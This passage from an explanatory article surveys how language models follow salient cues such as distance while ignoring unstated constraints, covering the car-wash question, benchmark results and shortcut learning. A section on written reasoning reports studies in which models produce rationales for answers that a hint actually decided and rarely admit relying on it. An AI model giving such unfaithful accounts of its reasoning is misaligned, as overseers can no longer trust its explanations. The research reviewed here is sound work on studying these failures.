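# Acting on salient cues without a deliberative check: how learned systems do it, how it is detected and reduced, and how it compares with human impulsivity

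## What it means to act on a cue without a check

A learned system is a program that gets its behaviour from training on data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Examples include the language models behind chat assistants, image classifiers, and software agents that browse, write code or place orders for a user. Such a system sometimes acts on whatever stands out in its input, even when a fact it had or could have worked out should have changed the action. For example, a chat assistant may advise a user to walk to a car wash because it is nearby, even though the user needs to bring the car. Psychologists would class some behaviour of this kind in people as impulsivity. In machines it has several names, including "shortcut" and "heuristic override", but these do not all cover the same cases, so it needs to be defined first.

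The behaviour is present when four conditions hold together:

1. Something stands out in the input, or in the system's own earlier output. This is the salient cue.
2. The cue favours one action.
3. A fact available to the system speaks against that action.
4. The fact does not change what the system does.

The first two conditions are easy to meet and do no harm. The cue may even be relevant, as the distance to a shop is to whether to walk there. The fault lies in the other two conditions, which both need careful treatment.

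A fact is plainly available when it is in the prompt. Availability is harder to judge for a hidden constraint, an unstated fact that rules out the action the cue favours, because the system has to infer it. A large language model learns an enormous number of facts in training, nearly all of them irrelevant to any given question, and somebody has to decide which ones it should have used. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) connects this to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 and which holds that a reasoning system has no principled method for knowing which unstated facts are relevant. The definition doesn't supply such a method either, but it can use people's judgments as a standard. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Model Says Walk*, where they wrote two versions of each test scenario, one with a constraint and one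 without. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a scenario only if at least four of the five agreed on the action and removing the constraint reversed their preference. "Available" here therefore means roughly that the system could reach the fact and that ordinary people would use it. Where people disagree, the definition doesn't settle whether a fact counts as available.

The fourth condition is that the action would stay the same if the one fact were changed and the cue were not, which means the fact did not decide the action. The fact may still have made the favoured action slightly less likely, but the condition holds as long as the action does not change. A right answer is therefore weak evidence that the fact decided the action. An assistant that tells everybody to phone ahead will seem thoughtful on the one day the shop is shut, even though it would have given the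 same advice on any other day.

A system acts on a cue without a deliberative check when no step, inside or outside the system, both tests the favoured action against the goal and the facts and can change that action. A step that reviews the facts but cannot change the action is not a check, however careful it looks. A check need not resemble thought, so a few lines of ordinary code that refuse a payment when the account number does not match the invoice would qualify.

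### Ignorance, considered mistakes and planned violations

Acting on a cue without a check can lead to the same wrong action as ignorance, a considered mistake or a planned violation. Suppose a woman reads a notice one morning that her usual bus will skip her street that evening. After work, she sees the bus pull in and gets on. She has acted on the cue, the arriving bus, and the notice made no difference to her decision. If the company had posted no notice, she would have boarded out of ignorance. If she had remembered the notice but boarded at half past six because she thought the diversion began at seven, when it had begun at six, she would have made a considered mistake, because she considered the fact but misjudged it. If she had boarded because it was the quickest way home, knowing that her ticket was not valid on that route, she would have committed a planned violation.

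HSE, Britain's regulator for health and safety at work, draws similar distinctions. It separates slips and lapses (pressing the wrong button, forgetting a step in a familiar task) from mistakes, in which someone does the wrong thing believing it right, and from violations, which are deliberate but usually well-meant departures from a rule. The categories matter because the remedies differ. HSE says good training is the key to avoiding mistakes but cannot eliminate slips, which better design can make less frequent. Cue-following in a language model does not fit neatly into these categories. A slip departs from the person's own plan, and a model that gives a bad recommendation often has no separate plan for the recommendation to depart from. Cue-following also somewhat resembles a mistake, because people in unfamiliar situations tend to fall back on rules they remember from similar ones. HSE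 warns that a single error can be hard to classify.

Ruling out ignorance as the reason for a machine's failure requires evidence about what information the system has. *BrainBench* (2026), a collection of commonsense brainteasers, argues that models which fail on them have the relevant knowledge, for instance that a car must be present for a repair, but do not activate it in context. That interpretation is natural, but it rests on test scores. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, examined the internal activations of two models. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads these activations, to distinguish prompts where a hidden constraint applied from paired prompts where they had removed it. The probe was right 94.5% of the time on one model and 88% on the other, so both models' activations contained something that distinguished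 the two kinds of prompt. It is less certain that this was the constraint, because a probe can also pick up incidental differences in wording. A network may also carry information that it never uses.

A planned violation looks different from cue-following because the rule still shapes the violator's behaviour: she has to work around it. The woman who knowingly boards with the wrong ticket watches for the inspector, while someone who boards on the cue alone behaves exactly as she would have without the notice.

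### From a prompt to an action

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lecture slides from Stanford divide generation into two steps. The model computes a probability for each possible next token from all the text so far, and then a sampling procedure draws one token from that distribution. The token is added to the text and the two steps repeat, as *Large Language Models* (Wollowski, 2024), a summary of a standard textbook chapter, also explains. A model's own words therefore become part of its input and can act as cues.

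A choice between two options comes down to the same arithmetic. In an example from the Stanford slides, the model receives an unfinished statement about the sentiment of the sentence "I like Jackie Chan", and the question is whether "positive" or "negative" is the likelier next word. Researchers often express such a comparison in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

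log-odds = ln( p(positive) / p(negative) ) = ln p(positive) − ln p(negative)

Log-odds of zero mean both options are equally likely, and a positive value means the first is more likely. If the log-odds are +2.2, the ratio is e^2.2, or about 9 to 1, so the first option has a probability of about 90% when only these two are counted.

The log-odds scale measures how far a fact moves a decision. The same shift can have very different effects on the probability of a choice depending on where it starts, so a fact can register in a model without changing its action. A fact that lowers an option's log-odds by 2 reduces its probability from 50% to about 12%. If the cue had already put the option at +5, the same fact reduces its probability only from 99.3% to 95.3%, and the model still chooses it nearly every time.

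A chain of thought is text that a model writes as reasoning before it answers or acts. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes it as a step-by-step rationale that looks interpretable to people and can improve performance. The model produces this reasoning one token at a time, like any other text and without separate machinery, then generates its answer from a context that includes the reasoning as well as the question. If the reasoning mentions the neglected fact, that fact can still affect the answer. Developers now train many models, known as reasoning models, to write such text at length before they answer.

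An agent is a model run in a loop. The model receives a description of the situation and produces a tool call, which is text that requests an action, for instance a structured line that asks a program to run a search or edit a file. The surrounding software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's context for the next round. LMU's *Introduction to Large Language Models*, a set of university course notes, describes agents that consult a language model for much of their work but also search the web, run specialised computations and call other programs. Because an agent can gather information before it acts, it can make checks that are not possible when a model answers a single question. Skipping a check can also do more harm, since a user can ignore bad advice but may not be able to recover a deleted file.

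### Why the fault is not speed

Following the obvious cue is usually a good policy. *BrainBench* points out that walking is mostly the sensible choice when a destination is nearby, and that its hardest puzzles are those where the response that would be right in most similar-sounding situations is wrong. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li and colleagues asked human raters to judge scenarios with and without a constraint that conflicted with the cue. With the constraint, raters chose the action it required in 96.5% of ratings. Without it, they chose that action in only 9.8% and followed the cue about nine times in ten. The researchers used these same ratings to select the scenarios, so the agreement is partly built in, and the figure does not show how often such constraints occur in ordinary life. Still, the pairs make it hard to blame the cue, since changing one fact is enough to turn the same cue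 from a good guide into a bad one.

A system that distrusted every cue would waste effort on the many cases where the obvious action is right, and it could easily over-activate, acting as if a constraint applied when it did not. Ideally, a system follows a cue unless other facts count against it. Speed is a separate matter, because a quick answer can still take the relevant fact into account.

### Fast and slow thinking, a loan from psychology

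Writers on this subject often use the terms "fast and slow thinking" or "System 1" and "System 2". The terms come from dual-process theory, the idea that human thought involves two kinds of processing, one quick and intuitive and the other deliberate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) traces the modern theory to the 1970s and credits Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans with one of the first explicit versions. AI researchers have since adopted these terms. *From System 1 to System 2* (2025), a survey, compares early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 to the slow system and presents them as an advance on ordinary language models, which answer quickly.

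The borrowed term fits well in one respect. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, hold that rapid, autonomous processes produce a default response, which stands unless reflective processing intervenes. The four conditions describe something very close to a default response that goes uninterrupted.

In other respects the terms are misleading. The psychologists Evans and Stanovich have stopped using the labels System 1 and System 2 because they suggest exactly two systems when there are probably many. They define reflective processing by its use of working memory and its support for hypothetical thinking, and say only that it tends to be slow. They also consider it a fallacy that intuition is always to blame for bias and reflection always responsible for correct answers. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, likewise finds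 no solid basis for believing that there are responses fast intuition cannot produce. *Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning* (2025) similarly cautions that researchers studying language models often assume System 1 means the wrong answer.

*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) relays a puzzle from the psychologists Newell, Lagnado and Shanks about how the slow process starts. If analysis begins only when someone detects a problem, and detecting a problem already takes analysis, then analysis cannot begin. Perhaps a fast process that needs little computation can flag a problem, which would weaken the objection. But the question of what triggers a check still matters for machines too.

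Machines may not have two kinds of process at all. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how models reason, notes that a standard transformer, the network design behind most language models, has a fixed depth. Each token passes through the same stack of layers, so "slow thinking" in such a model mostly means writing more tokens. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) calls the parallel with human thought "functional rather than mechanistic", meaning that it concerns inputs and outputs. Dual-process terms do little harm when used only in that sense.

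### Written reasoning as evidence of a check

A chain of thought that gives reasons for an answer does not necessarily mean that the model tested the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews an experiment in which Turpin and colleagues reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. The pattern biased models towards particular answers, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. When the bias pointed to a wrong answer, the models still produced detailed reasoning to support it. Training for reasoning reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that reasoning models acknowledge their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time.

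In some of these cases, the answer may come before the reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* calls this post-hoc reasoning and calls the earlier answer the pre-committed answer. Such reasoning does not count as a check, because it could not have changed the action.

It is just as unsafe to infer that a model made no check because it wrote none. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* reports that models sometimes make an error in their written steps and still reach the correct answer, without correcting the error in the text. Models can also take steps that they never write. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) used puzzles that join two facts through a link the prompt leaves out. Such a puzzle might go from a national park to the capital of its country without naming the country. Google's Gemma-2-27B reached high accuracy when given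 20 examples, and the researchers found evidence that it first formed an internal representation of the missing link. This shows that a model can infer something unstated and use it without writing it down, although joining two facts is not the same as testing an action against them.

Written reasoning can still affect a model's answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) discusses work in which it did so more on computationally heavy problems and in models tuned for reasoning, while larger untuned models answered without relying on it. Everyday questions with a tempting cue need very little computation, so written reasoning may well affect those answers less, though this is a guess from the general pattern. Better evidence comes from the test in the fourth condition, which changes the fact, keeps the cue and checks whether the action changes.

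## How the strength of a cue sets the answer

Researchers can also keep the fact the same and vary the strength of the cue, to find out how strong the cue must be before the fact stops affecting the answer. Much of this work began with a one-line question on social media.

### The car-wash question

On 15 February 2026, a Mastodon user posted four leading language models' answers to the question of whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four followed the salient cue, the short distance, and recommended walking, despite the unstated constraint that the car has to be there too.

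The question spread quickly, and four days later Wunderlich published a larger trial, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. He gave the models the question with no other instructions and had each one choose "drive" or "walk" and state a reason. On a single run, 11 chose "drive". He then asked every model ten more times, and only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Another 15 were right at least once, and 33 never were.

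The stated reasons for walking were nearly always that the distance is short and that walking is efficient and saves fuel. Some of the right answers were no better reasoned. On the single run, Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" with the argument that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the ten repeats it produced the same argument but chose "walk" every time. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still chose "walk".

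In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the IBM scientist Chris Hay suggests that the models that fail are typically small or have "thinking" switched off. Wunderlich's results fit this only loosely, since the lightweight Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right ten times out of ten and Kimi K2 Thinking only twice. Hay's colleague Marina Danilevsky adds that the question no longer works as a test because models have since learned it from the web. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models, 22 still chose "walk" and 12 chose "drive", so not all models had learned the answer by then. But a correct answer may now be memorized, which is a good reason to vary the question.

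### Varying the distance

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li and colleagues measured how the answer changes with the distance. They started the model's reply with "Final:" and read off the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word. The score is the log-odds of walking over driving, so a positive score favours walking. Because the model generates no text, the score is the same every time and captures the immediate answer, before any written reasoning. They scored seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Five are from the Qwen family, and two, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, are from OpenAI.

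They set the distance to 14 values between 10 metres and 100 kilometres and averaged over several phrasings at each one. As a control, they asked the same question about going to a coffee shop. The distance should decide that answer, because someone who wants coffee does not need to bring a car, but it should make no difference for the car wash.

| Model | Coffee shop, score at 10 m | Car wash, score at 10 m | Average shift over all distances | Coffee shop: first distance favouring "drive" | Car wash: first distance favouring "drive" |
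|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 500 m | 10 m |

The car-wash scores are lower than the coffee-shop scores in every row, so the constraint does have an effect. But six of the seven models still favour walking to the car wash at short range and switch to driving only as the distance grows. In effect, the need to bring the car makes these models treat the car wash as if it were somewhat farther away. (The "never" is no misprint. GPT-OSS-20B favoured walking to the coffee shop even at 100 kilometres, so the immediate answers are not always sensible in the control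 either.)

### Why a shift is not enough

If the constraint gated the decision, the car-wash scores would form a flat line. Once the car has to come along, it does not matter whether the car wash is 10 metres or 10 kilometres away, and the score should stay well below zero throughout. The alternative is an additive shift, in which the constraint adds a fixed weight on the side of driving and the distance keeps all its influence. With s for the score, d for the distance, K for a large number and c for the weight of the constraint:

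gating: s_wash(d) = −K at every distance

additive shift: s_wash(d) = s_coffee(d) − c

Under an additive shift, the model chooses "drive" only when the coffee-shop score is below c. A strong cue can therefore outweigh the constraint even if the constraint has the same effect at every distance.

Li and colleagues found a result much closer to the additive shift. They ran the sweep on two more errands, filling up at a gas station and replacing a flat tyre at a tyre shop, giving 21 model–errand pairs. In all 21, the errand's curve rose and fell with the coffee-shop curve, with a correlation of at least 0.80 (1 would be a perfect linear match), and lay below it on average.

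GPT-OSS-120B shows how a shift can produce the right answer. At 10 metres its coffee-shop score is +0.9, which gives "walk" a probability of about 71%. Its average shift for the car wash is −2.5. Adding the two gives −1.6, and the probability of "drive" is then

1 / (1 + e^−1.6) ≈ 83%

The measured score at that distance was −2.1, or about 89% for "drive", so the average shift slightly understates the effect there. An invented model with a coffee-shop score of +6 could respond to the constraint by the same amount. Its score would fall to +3.5, and it would still choose "walk" about 97% of the time. Someone who saw only the answers would conclude that the first model had understood about the car and the second had not, although the constraint moved both scores equally.

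The results from the real models support this. Four of them shifted by more than GPT-OSS-120B did, and all four still chose "walk" at short range. Qwen3-4B shifted the most, by 10.1 on average, but started from +26.7. A model with more extreme probabilities will have larger numbers in every column, so each shift should be judged relative to the same model's preference for walking. GPT-OSS-120B had hardly any preference to overcome. On the tyre-shop errand its average shift was only −0.5, and at 10 metres its score was +0.4, slightly in favour of walking.

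GPT-OSS-120B's success on the car wash question may also be fragile. In Wunderlich's trial, the same model chose "drive" in only one of ten runs. That trial used different wording and asked for a reason, and nobody has established which difference matters.

The additive shift is only an approximation. A correlation ignores differences in level and steepness, so two curves can correlate strongly even though the gap between them varies. The gap for GPT-OSS-20B is steady (1.9 at 10 metres and 2.0 on average). For Qwen3-8B it is 8.8 at 10 metres but only 4.9 on average, so the constraint had a larger effect where the pull towards walking was strongest. This is slightly closer to gating, but none of the curves is flat. The results also describe only how input relates to output in seven open-weight models, not the mechanism inside them. Five models passed Wunderlich's trial, but the results don't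 show whether they gate the decision or only have a large enough shift, because either would give the right answer at 50 metres.

An earlier version of *The Model Says Walk* reported that the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence on the score as the goal. Li and colleagues obtained such ratios by replacing either the phrase about the distance or the phrase about the goal and comparing how far the score moved. In the current version, they report that the ratio depends heavily on the replacement. With GPT-OSS-120B, the distance counted for 4.5 times as much as the goal when they blanked the phrases out, but only half as much when they substituted vaguer ones. Some replacements are also more drastic than others. The vague phrase "not far from my home" still implies a short distance, whereas the contradictory one puts the car wash 100 kilometres away. The old range matches what the contradictory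 phrases alone produce in the six models of the earlier version. The researchers now treat the ratios only as a rough ranking, and the distance sweeps are much better evidence.

### Other cues and other constraints

To find out whether the problem extends beyond short distances and absent cars, Li and colleagues built the Heuristic Override Benchmark, or HOB, a set of 500 prompts about everyday decisions. It uses four kinds of cue: an option is near, quick or cheap, or has a name that sounds right, such as a gas station for a tyre repair. These cues compete with five kinds of constraint:

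- **Presence:** an object has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash.
- **Capability:** the means cannot do the job, as when someone would have to carry a sofa home on foot.
- **Validity:** something the plan relies on is not true, such as that the car can be driven when it has a flat tyre.
- **Scope:** the business does not offer the service.
- **Procedure:** a step or a time window is missing, for instance because the shop has closed.

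The benchmark includes 15 of the 20 possible combinations. The researchers ran each prompt ten times on each of 14 models and had another language model grade the answers.

On the 142 basic prompts in which a constraint applied, the models were right 84.2% of the time on average, ranging from 70.6% for GPT-OSS-120B to 93.5% for Kimi K2.5. They did worst on presence constraints, at 61.5%, well below procedure, the next lowest, at 81.7%. They did best on validity, at 93.3%. GPT-OSS-120B, the only model that had favoured driving to the car wash in the sweeps, scored just 31.7% on presence constraints, so it had not learned a general rule about bringing the object along. The models were also inconsistent, and on average a model got only 69.3% of these prompts right all ten times. Some of the right answers probably came from a habit of choosing the more cautious option, since accuracy fell to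 73.9% on prompts rewritten to remove the constraint.

If the cue and the constraint have additive effects on the answer, a weaker cue should lead to fewer errors. HOB has 19 scenarios with strong, medium and weak versions of the same cue. Accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strong cue to 76.1% with the medium one and 84.3% with the weak one, and 12 of the 14 models followed this order. This improvement could occur without better reasoning, because when the car wash is two miles away, the distance already favours driving.

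This result is tentative for two reasons. First, the earlier version of the paper, which counted a prompt as correct only if all ten answers were right, found no steady rise. Its figures were 62.8% for strong cues, 56.2% for medium and 59.6% for weak. Second, in the only scenario the paper prints in full, all three versions of the prompt leave out that the user wants the car washed. They ask only whether to walk or drive to a car wash at a given distance, so "walk" is a fair reply.

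A larger, newer set of puzzles supports the same conclusion. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 models on 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, surrounded by numbers that prompt a calculation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, spotted the impossibility and declined to go along in only 54.8% of cases. Models avoided the trap less often when a request contained more numbers, and this held for each of the four types of trap. Because the researchers kept requests that a strong model had already failed, the scores are weak evidence of how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

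### Is the question at fault?

Many people who saw the car-wash replies blamed the question. IBM quotes one who called it a "Stupid and unclear example." A serious argument supports this complaint. People who need to get a car washed do not usually wonder how to travel 50 metres to the car wash, so a listener who assumes that the question has a point may look for an interpretation in which both walking and driving make sense. Perhaps the car is already at the car wash and its owner wants to get there. In that case "walk" is sensible advice, and the model has at worst misinterpreted the question.

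Human answers give this argument some support. Wunderlich had a polling company put the same question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". The poll doesn't show how many of the others read the question differently and how many tapped a button without thinking, but it does show that not everybody finds the answer obvious. Claude Opus 4.5 may also have read the question differently, since it advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through.

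In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed a 100-metre version of the question in all 20 trials. When the prompt also gave the car's model, location and parking status, the success rate rose to 30%. The missing details therefore mattered, but they don't seem to be the whole problem, since the model still gave the wrong answer most of the time. This result comes from one model and a small number of trials.

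The other errands vary in how well they test the objection. On the gas-station question, the six models that always failed the car-wash question chose "drive" for only 3 of 36 combinations of model and phrasing. But that question is nearly as odd as the original, and someone could walk over with a fuel can. The tyre-shop question is a worse test because Li and colleagues count "drive" as correct for a person with a flat tyre, although their own benchmark gives driving on a flat tyre as an example of something that won't work. Walking over to buy a tyre or ask for help seems reasonable.

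Two further sweeps, on six of the models, used more natural choices. In one, a cheaper business could not provide the service that the customer needed, and the researchers varied its price. In the other, the shopper had to get a large purchase home, and they varied the distance. Here the models did well: five of the six respected the constraint at every price, and four of the six did so at every distance. This suggests that the oddness of the car-wash question, or something else particular to it, makes it unusually hard. Yet the scores with the constraint still tended to follow the scores without it, with correlations from 0.51 to 0.94. The constraint had simply shifted them far enough to keep the answer right, which looks like gating to anybody who sees only the answers. GPT-OSS-20B, with a smaller shift, respected the constraint at only 46% of the prices. (Sweeps of the time saved and of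 how car-related a shop's name sounds had control curves that never crossed zero, so they allow no such comparison.)

Presence constraints also remain difficult outside this one question. The models in *BrainBench* averaged about 40% on brainteasers with an unstated physical constraint. The strongest evidence against the objection comes from the scenarios on which Li and colleagues' human raters agreed. On those, ten models took the required action in 73% of samples when the constraint was presence, compared with 92% or more for every other kind of constraint. One of the scenarios asks whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, and the models chose "drive" only 46% of the time.

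## How training gives a surface cue its pull

The distance sweeps show that a short distance pulls most of the tested models towards "walk", but not why. The usual explanation is shortcut learning, in which a system learns to rely on a feature that predicts the right answer in its training data but is not what the task is about. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of this one problem, and suggested that it may affect all learning systems, including animals and people.

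### Ninety-five examples and five exceptions

Suppose a network has to learn a yes-or-no label from 100 training examples. A cue agrees with the label in 95 of them, and a rule that is harder to extract from the input agrees in all 100. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps that reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the answers are. Every example contributes to the gradient, which gives the direction of each step.

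Under logistic loss, a standard choice for such tasks, the size of an example's contribution depends on its margin m, the log-odds that the network gives to the correct label:

loss = ln(1 + e^−m)

gradient factor = 1 / (1 + e^m)

The gradient factor equals the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. It is 0.5 at a margin of zero, where training starts. At a margin of 4 it is about 0.018, so an example the network already gets right with that confidence adds almost nothing to the gradient. At −4, where the network is confidently wrong, it is 0.982.

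As long as the network uses only the cue, the 95 ordinary examples all share one positive margin, and the five exceptions have the negative of that margin. The table sums the gradient factors for each group.

| Margin from the cue | Sum over the 95 | Sum over the 5 | Net push on the cue's weight | Net push on the rule's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.5 | 2.5 | +45 | +50 |
| 2.94 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 0 | +9.5 |
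| 4 | 1.7 | 4.9 | −3.2 | +6.6 |

The 95 ordinary examples and the five exceptions push the cue's weight in opposite directions, and the pushes balance at a margin of ln(95/5), or about 2.94. By then the push towards the rule has dropped from 50 to 9.5. Half of that comes from the ordinary examples, but they don't favour the rule over the cue, because more weight on either would reduce their loss equally well. Only the exceptions favour the rule. Without them nothing would push the cue's weight down, and once all 100 examples had a margin of 4, the push towards the rule would be 1.8 and still falling.

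This cannot be the whole explanation. As the first row of the table shows, training at first pushes the network more strongly towards the rule than towards the cue, because the rule is right more often. A network that could read both directly from the input would learn the rule at least as fast as the cue, so a network learns the cue faster only if the cue is easier to learn.

### Why the easier feature gets ahead

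Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple features over complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) measured it in datasets where each feature predicted the label perfectly on its own. The trained networks relied only on the simplest feature. They still classified perfectly when the researchers scrambled the complex features, but their performance fell to about the level of guessing when the researchers scrambled the simplest one instead.

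The dominant feature can then keep the network from learning other features, an effect called gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term and describes a network trained to classify cats and dogs using pictures altered so that light intensity revealed the class. The whiskers and outlines were still there, but the network did not learn them. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. In one demonstration, the researchers shifted two groups of points slightly so that a straight line could just separate them. The network then used only the horizontal position, and neither longer training nor several standard remedies changed this. The paper's proof covers two features in a simplified, linear approximation of a network. The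 paper also notes that starvation can keep a network from overfitting to weaker features if the dominant one remains reliable after training.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, dropped the linear approximation, but only for a two-layer network. Their rule was exclusive-or: the label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input helps on its own. The cue was a third input that usually matches the label. They proved that the network learns the cue first, exponentially fast, and that the cue then suppresses learning of the rule. If exceptions, where the cue doesn't match the label, are rare enough, the trained network is right on nearly all ordinary examples and wrong on nearly all exceptions, even with enough data to have learned the rule had the cue been absent.

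The proof counts exceptions as "rare enough" only if their share shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only simulations and an idealised calculation. In a simulation with 100 inputs, the rule stayed suppressed when one example in ten was an exception, but eventually emerged when there were more exceptions. In the idealised calculation, the rule grows about three times as fast with five exceptions in 100 as with one. The network never discarded the cue; some neurons carried the cue, others carried the rule, and the output added them together. This resembles the additive shift in the car-wash scores, but a simulation with ten neurons is weak evidence about a language model.

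A surface cue's pull depends on the amount of training data as well as the share of exceptions. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, in which a learner favors the rule that minimizes the total bits needed to describe the rule and correct its errors. Suppose, for illustration, that a cue has 5% exceptions, which add an average of about 0.29 bits per example. A rule that takes 1,000 more bits to describe but has no exceptions gives a smaller total after about 3,500 examples. On this theory, more data can move a learner from a shortcut to the real rule, but it can also do harm by leading the learner to adopt a complicated cue that is unreliable elsewhere.

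### Pictures, sentences and a coin

Researchers had observed shortcuts in trained systems long before these proofs. If most training photographs of cows show pasture, a classifier can do well by recognising grass. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes 2018 work by Beery and colleagues in which classifiers gave different answers for the same object in different surroundings. In a more controlled test, *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) laid textures over ordinary photographs. When the texture predicted the label early in training, models often failed on pictures where the texture and object did not match. They did better when the texture was just as visible but less predictive, which suggests that a cue's pull comes from its reliability as well as its visibility. Later training on pictures with a predictive texture could quickly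 undo this improvement. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that, as expected, models trained on coloured digits learned colour rapidly at first, and shape became dominant only later.

The classic demonstration in language is HANS, a test set from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A model can often answer correctly by checking whether the second sentence reuses the words of the first. But "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not follow from "The judge was thanked by the lawyer", even though every word of it appears there. HANS contains many such cases, in which the second sentence does not follow despite reusing the first in one of three ways: its words in any order, an unbroken run of its words, or a complete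 grammatical part of it. Models trained on a standard inference dataset, including BERT, then among the best available, did very poorly on these cases.

Experiments with the video game CoinRun extend the demonstration from labels to actions. In the game, an agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%, so the trained agent probably collected most of its coins by accident.

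The coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, so the reward did not distinguish "reach the coin" from "go right". Langosco and colleagues therefore describe the agents as competently pursuing the wrong goal, which is different from failing to check an action against the right one. When they placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents did much better. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication, found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. But in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the top right corner, agents kept relying on location until the cheese's position varied over quite a large area.

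### What language-model pretraining adds

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Many features can help with one prediction, including a stock phrase, the topic and the meaning. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) argues that once a model has learned the easiest of these, its loss drops even if it has not learned the deeper ones. This is the starvation account applied to text. The proofs for small classifiers do not establish it for large language models, but researchers have measured part of the order in which these models learn. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, reviews evidence that language models learn the frequencies of single words and word pairs very early. It also raises the possibility that models favour patterns because they are frequent, and that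 these patterns often happen to be simple too.

How often a question and its answer appear in training text probably affects how a model responds. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that language models would do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text and, to a lesser degree, when the question is likely, even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant. A riddle repeated on thousands of web pages is a likely question with a likely answer, so a model may still give that answer when someone changes a word that makes it wrong.

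In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested this with 30 well-known riddles and an altered version of each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered 84.9% of the originals correctly but only 50.7% of the altered versions. One hundred people did better on the altered versions than on the originals, so the altered versions are not harder in themselves.

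The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models that had memorized a riddle had 43% higher odds of solving it and 24% lower odds of solving its twin. This is among the most direct evidence that familiarity with a riddle helps on the original and hurts on the twin. It is still a correlation, because nobody retrained the models without the riddles. None of the models used a thinking mode. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found a similar drop in 11 models on altered logic puzzles, and prompts that asked for structured thinking reduced the drop but did not eliminate it.

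A shortcut can also affect the written reasoning where a check might have happened. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained models on artificial arithmetic problems in which certain numbers partly revealed the solution. Throughout training, the models skipped reasoning steps more often on problems that contained those numbers.

### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

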